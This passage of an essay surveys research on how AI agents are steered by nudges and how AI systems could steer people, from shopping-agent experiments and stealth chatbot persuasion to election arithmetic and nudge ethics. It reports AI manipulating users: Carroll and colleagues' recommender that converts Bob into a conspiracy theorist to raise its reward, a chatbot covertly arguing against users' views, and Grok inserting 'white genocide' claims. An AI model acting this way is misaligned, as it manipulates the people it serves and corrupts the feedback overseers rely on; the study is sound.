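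When the two products had the same price and rating, the added line had an effect of more than 50 points on five of the models. The researchers did not test people on those pairs, and people might also follow a "best seller" label if they had nothing else to go on. Some of the added lines were not nudges by the usual definition. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which had one of the largest effects, is a good reason to choose a product.

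Newer models remain easy to steer. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery store, where each bought six products. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often agents picked the product the researchers wanted them to pick.

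| | Without extra reasoning | With extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 48% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Message that other shoppers preferred it | 96% | 98% |

The default added about 42 points for agents without extra reasoning, compared with an average of 27 in the human experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it acts, weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the message about other shoppers. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to accept a ticked box automatically but more responsive to something that looks like evidence. Results varied widely between models. Reasoning cut the share of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents that kept the default from 84% to 48%, leaving the default with almost no effect on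 that model.

In the basket game, extra reasoning also made some models behave more like people, though not consistently. Dolan reports that the researchers estimate running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much.

### How an agent can change a choice and leave the preference alone

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a kettle. Two kettles would suit her equally well, but one is listed as recommended by experts, so the agent buys that one. She still wants what she wanted before, a decent kettle at a fair price, but the seller has determined which one she gets. If a researcher later asked her to choose between the two kettles, her answer would show no effect of the nudge.

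A shopper whose AI agent buys for her can't resent a message she never saw, so the seller doesn't have to worry about her distrust. A warning on the page would reach only the agent. The shopper might notice a pattern after several purchases, but only if she kept checking what the agent could have bought instead.

The nudge does the shopper no harm if the kettles are equally good, but it harms her if the agent buys the recommended one when it is worse or more expensive. The shopping study is somewhat reassuring here, because the added line moved GPT-5 by 53 points when price and rating were equal but by only 13 when they could differ, so real differences between products often outweighed the nudge.

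Users can also protect themselves by telling the agent what they care about. Cherep and colleagues gave some agents a short description of the user. When it said she did not trust expert recommendations, they had almost no effect on the agents' choices. When it said she valued them highly, the agents followed them nearly every time and mostly ignored price and rating. The agents treated a mild preference almost as an order, which could also lead to bad purchases.

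This protection works only for preferences that the user has and thinks to mention. Someone buying a kettle may have no view on expert recommendations until she sees one. On the constructed-preference view, she would normally form her preference while comparing the products. When she delegates the purchase, she hands that step to the agent.

Sellers may already be adapting to AI shoppers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh define mecha-nudging as changing how options appear to influence AI agents without making the choice noticeably harder for people. They analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained more information that helps predict which products an AI would select. The increase was over 40% of the largest increase possible on their measure, and it did not appear in categories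 such as art, where buyers dislike signs of AI. The data are observational and can't show what sellers intended. Some may have been trying to attract AI shoppers, while others may have copied successful listings without knowing why they sold.

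## What the nudge record implies about steering at AI scale

Judging by the trials of letters and reminders, AI systems will steer people only slightly. Judging by the trials of defaults, they could steer people a great deal. The case for weak steering has three premises:

1. Messages change choices by a percentage point or two.
2. AI systems influence people by the same means.
3. Reaching more people does not increase the effect on each of them.

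The case for strong steering also has three:

1. Defaults change choices by tens of percentage points.
2. AI systems will set many of people's defaults.
3. People rarely override a default.

### Is AI influence like a letter?

Letters and texts change behavior by about one or two percentage points on average. The average effect across the full record of the American nudge units is 1.4 points, and the two vaccine megastudies found averages of about one and two points. Most of these messages promoted things that many recipients already approved of, so a message promoting something unwelcome would probably have a smaller effect.

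But a chatbot can also answer objections, which a letter can't. In the fund experiment, chatbots moved investors' choices by 24 to 29 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could have similar effects in ordinary use. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

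The open conversation shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted it by one point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 4.

The quiet version had few chances to persuade anyone. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The quiet version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on the researchers' three-question scale. If all of that came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.06 (0.034 / 0.6), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Passing mentions therefore seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

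In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a one-sidedly favourable view of it to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently shift opinion once the subject comes up.

A company could make its chatbot raise a subject more often, but users might notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode became public. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

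That conclusion is less reassuring when people ask for advice. A bank's chatbot doesn't need to work a fund into the conversation if the customer has just asked which fund to buy. Chances to steer probably come up much more often in shopping, health and personal finance than in politics.

### Does scale change the effect on each person?

If everyone reads the same message alone, sending it to more people doesn't increase its effect on each person. A sender with millions of users can test many versions and keep the best, but the gain is limited. In the earlier calculation, even perfect knowledge of which nudges would work raised the average effect only from d = 0.08 to d = 0.25.

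Scale could matter more if people influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve social media posts on subjects such as feminism, atheism and climate change without changing their meaning. The rewritten posts still tended to lean one way on each subject, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism.

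The researchers then modelled a network in which an AI system rewrites what people post. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, she averages her original opinion with the rewritten opinions of the people she follows.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 1, so that an opinion of 0.5 reads as 0.525. If people give their original opinion a weight of 20% and other people's posts 80%, opinion settles at the value of x where

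x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.95x + 0.05),

which is about 0.583. That is a shift of 0.083, more than three times the slant in the first posts, because people who have moved a little write posts that the AI then moves a little further. If people give their original opinion half the weight instead, the shift is only 0.024.

These results come from a mathematical model and simulations. They show that many small slants can add up when people are easily influenced by one another, but not how often that happens.

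### Will AI systems set the defaults?

Defaults move choices by tens of percentage points. The average effect in the human experiments was 27 points, and the Afghan savings default added 40. These effects depend partly on somebody carrying out the default, as a payroll department does with pension contributions.

The premise that AI systems will set many defaults is a forecast, though a reasonable one. An assistant that buys groceries or books flights picks an option that stands unless its user objects. It may also create defaults for purchases that never had one, such as a kettle.

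The user may find it hard to see what influenced the agent's choice. Frey and Ethayarajh found that Etsy listings that had become more informative for AI models had changed little or not at all for human readers, so a shopper looking at the same page might not notice the change.

Many employees eventually join a pension plan or change their contribution rate, so the claim that people rarely override defaults is too strong. People are most likely to keep a default when they care little about the choice or find switching a nuisance.

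An AI assistant could make switching much easier. In the earlier bell-curve example, a switching cost of $250 kept 47% of employees at whichever default they got. If an assistant filled in the forms and cut that cost to $10, only 2% would stay for that reason. But employees would then rely on the assistant to tell them when to switch, so some of the employer's influence would pass to whoever controls the assistant.

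Neither argument therefore holds for AI steering in general. A system that has to get someone's attention and persuade her to act is likely to have little effect unless she has asked for advice, but one that acts unless she objects can have a large effect, especially on choices she cares little about.

### What the nudge trials left out

In *Hypernudge* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that digital systems can steer people far better than ordinary nudges. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every car, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to each driver, and if the driver ignores it, the app works out a new one from the car's position and the traffic. A hypernudge is a nudge like the app's, which a system keeps adjusting in response to what the person does and what it learns from everyone else.

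Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily strong, but the article is a legal and political argument and does not measure their effects. The vaccine studies that picked the best text for each patient found small or uncertain gains. However, they picked only once, whereas hypernudging repeats the selection until something works.

Matching options to people's tastes can still leave room for steering. In the hotel and coffee study, Halimeh and colleagues recommended only products that fitted what each participant had asked for, but reframing the explanations still changed which ones people chose.

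Most trials also lasted only days or weeks, and the few longer ones had mixed results. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks. Persuasion can last, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that five to ten months later, the AI's effect was much smaller but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable.

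The trials provide even less evidence about trust in a companion that someone has talked to for years. In Velez and colleagues' trial, users' average trust in the assistant had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale before the quiet persuasion began. The month-long experiment with friendly chatbots did not test whether people would take a trusted companion's advice about something else.

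Several influences may also push the same way at once. Suppose half of a population would choose an option, and each of ten influences has an effect size of d = 0.05, like the nudge units' letters. One of them would raise the share to about 52%. If all ten pushed the same way and their effects added up, the share would reach 71%. If each pushed in a random direction, they would typically move the share by only about seven points. The piranha argument does not rule out many small effects that somebody coordinates. But full addition probably overstates the combined effect, since the extra features in the CVS booster texts added very little to a basic reminder.

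The largest omission from the nudge record may be control over what people see. A trial that changes one message can't measure the effect of such control, because someone who gets a slanted letter can still read a newspaper or ask a friend. Yeung cites a report that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300, so the ranking largely determined which ones users saw. Yeung also discusses "digital gerrymandering", Jonathan Zittrain's term for a platform using such power to influence how people vote. If one AI system selects the news, summarises it and answers questions about it, people may not come across the facts that would make them doubt what it tells them.

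### Systems that can change the preferences they serve

An AI system could steer people without anyone intending it. Developers often train systems to maximise a reward, a score meant to represent what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this training usually treats people's preferences as fixed. If the system can change those preferences, it may score better by making people easier to please.

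In their example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want them and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each later one at +100. Showing him nothing scores zero. Over two rounds the system breaks even by showing him conspiracies, and over three it comes out ahead:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. He will be satisfied by the end, although he would have objected at the start.

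Planning less far ahead prevents this result but can cause other problems. A system that optimizes only for the next click may show clickbait, which pleases users now but erodes their trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each has a flaw.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
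| Preferences at the end | Any change counts as a success if people end up approving |
| Preferences at the start | It may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on those, and unwanted influence is still possible |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | There may be little or nothing it can do |
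| Preferences about the next step only | It may use clickbait, and it can't plan |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of preferences the person could come to have | It may act only if none of them would object, which often means doing nothing |

Serving a person's original wishes can even make them worse off. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

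These examples show what a system could gain by changing people, but not how easily it could change them. Most nudge trials show changes in what people choose rather than lasting changes in what they value, so converting Bob might be far harder than the example assumes. But the friendly chatbots came close to the pattern Carroll and colleagues describe, since they made people want AI companionship more without any detectable benefit.

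### A million votes from one percentage point

Suppose 100 million people vote, and an AI system raises one candidate's share by a single percentage point. That is a million votes. Each one leaves one side and joins the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by two million. This could reverse a result of 50.9% to 49.1%, although 99% of voters chose as they would have anyway. (If some people moved the other way, more than a million changed their vote.)

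Almost everyone could truthfully say that the system had not affected their vote. The shift would also be hard to detect. In an evenly divided electorate, a randomised trial would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a one-point effect.

Opposing steerers reduce the total. If one system reaches 60 million voters and moves them a point towards one candidate, and another reaches 40 million and moves them a point towards the rival, the net shift is

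600,000 − 400,000 = 200,000 votes.

If the two had equal reach, they would cancel out completely and leave the election result unchanged, but each would still have changed half a million people's votes.

Suppose that 100 companies each serve a million voters, and each company's system shifts its users' votes by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes, in one direction or the other. The net shift depends on how many of the systems push in the same direction.

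| Relation between the systems | Typical net shift |
|---|---|
| Each leans in a random direction | 100,000 votes |
| Correlation of 0.25 between any two | about 510,000 votes |
| All lean the same way, or one company serves everyone | 1,000,000 votes |

Competition between companies protects an election only if their systems differ. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families had largely similar slants, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. The companies' influence could therefore add up even if they didn't coordinate.

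A single dominant provider could change the direction for everyone at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature on the social network X that asks Grok to explain a post. Grok gave supporting context more often for anti-abortion posts than for posts favouring abortion rights. They traced the difference to one guideline X had given the model. Outsiders could find the guideline because X had published how the feature worked.

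*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that even if all users had equal access to persuasive AI, power could flow to the companies that supply it.

Cheap persuasion could also affect how divided a society is. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support but can't be sure which policy it will want next. If only 10% of people support a policy, the elite has to win over another 40%. If opinion is evenly split, persuading a few is enough. The elite therefore gains from a divided public, and cheaper persuasion lets it create one faster. In a version with two rival elites, each also has a reason to move opinion to where the other would struggle to reverse it, so cheap persuasion does not always increase division.

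### Trusting majorities, individuals or a benevolent steerer

One-point shifts threaten only narrow majorities. A vote of 60% to 40% would easily survive one, but a vote of 50.4% to 49.6% might reflect only which steerer reached more people. Majorities are also more vulnerable on subjects few people have thought about. The experimenters chose basic income partly because they expected many Americans to lack firm views on it, and one conversation then moved support by 21 points.

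A person's choice is good evidence of what they want when it stays the same under different presentations, as it did for 63% of the employees in Goldin and Reck's retirement data. Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) similarly suggests that regulators should presume people's choices about their own lives deserve respect, provided those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. A steerer who controls the information can leave people inadequately informed without anyone noticing.

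Asking for consent does little to solve this. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. Disclosure also did not protect the landlord's tenants from the default option he set.

If majorities and individuals are this open to influence, it may seem better to let a well-meaning expert or AI system steer them. Defenders of nudging can say that someone has to set the default anyway. *Misconceptions about nudges* adds that people remain free to choose and that many nudges, such as calorie labels and warnings, help them choose for themselves.

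Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) quotes the democratic objection that experts have no special knowledge of what ordinary people want. If the public can't comment on or correct the experts' plans, the experts have no systematic way to discover their own mistakes. An employer, for instance, could not tell from enrolment figures alone which of its staff the default had served badly.

An AI system could collect far more feedback than a government office, but this doesn't answer the objection if the system can change what people approve of, because their approval then no longer shows whether it has made a mistake. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would give excellent ratings to the recommender that shaped his views.

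### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein call a nudge good if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) divides nudges into three groups. One group helps people do what they already want, as when a text reminds a forgetful patient to take his pills. Another helps people who want to resist a temptation, such as smokers trying to quit. The test works well for both groups because people approve of the nudge both before and after it.

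It is less clear how many people want help with temptation. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% said yes. In a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objects that the question covered problems of any size in any part of life. The question also began by saying that many people have such problems, which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button".

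The third group is the hard one, because the nudge creates the preference people later use to judge it. A woman whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Both defaults pass the test, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Sunstein replies that the test still rules out nudges people dislike afterwards. When several nudges pass, planners can directly study which one makes people's lives go better, or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, give a similar answer for life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with either option. They think measures of welfare may settle such cases, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether two very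 different lives can be compared.

Sugden thinks the problem is more fundamental. Suppose a doctor stresses the benefits of an operation, and a patient agrees to have it. Shortly before surgery, the patient reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. His judgement depends on how he last saw the facts presented, so the doctor can't use it to decide which presentation to use. A system that controlled what he read could keep him from seeing the website, and he would continue to approve of his decision.

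An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge. This would protect Bob, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023) that it can fail. He imagines someone who values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. After adopting, she would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. She would prefer parenthood both before and after, so under this rule a government could nudge her towards it, although she would be far less satisfied with her life.

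Pettigrew's solution is to weigh her present and future values together. If the present counts for three-quarters, parenthood scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

which is less than the 120 for staying childless, so the nudge fails. Before and after the nudge, the person must favour it on a weighted score of this kind.

The weighted test can also approve a change that the person doesn't want now. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a woman values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once she had a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and the nudge passes. Judged beforehand, it would pass if her future self had more than one-thirtieth of the weight. A system that could make people intensely pleased with the changes it had made to them would therefore pass the test easily.

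Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to one they don't recognise as themselves. That would help someone who could foresee the change. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, and someone steering their preferences might influence that decision too.

None of these tests works if whoever is doing the steering also controls the evidence. People would need to hear the opposing case and answer a neutral question from someone else, both before the steering begins and after it stops. AI might help with such checks. Richard Mills, Stuart Mills and Sunstein have built a browser plug-in that uses AI to flag potentially manipulative web designs as people browse, according to New Economics Papers. Its users would still have to trust whoever decides what it flags.
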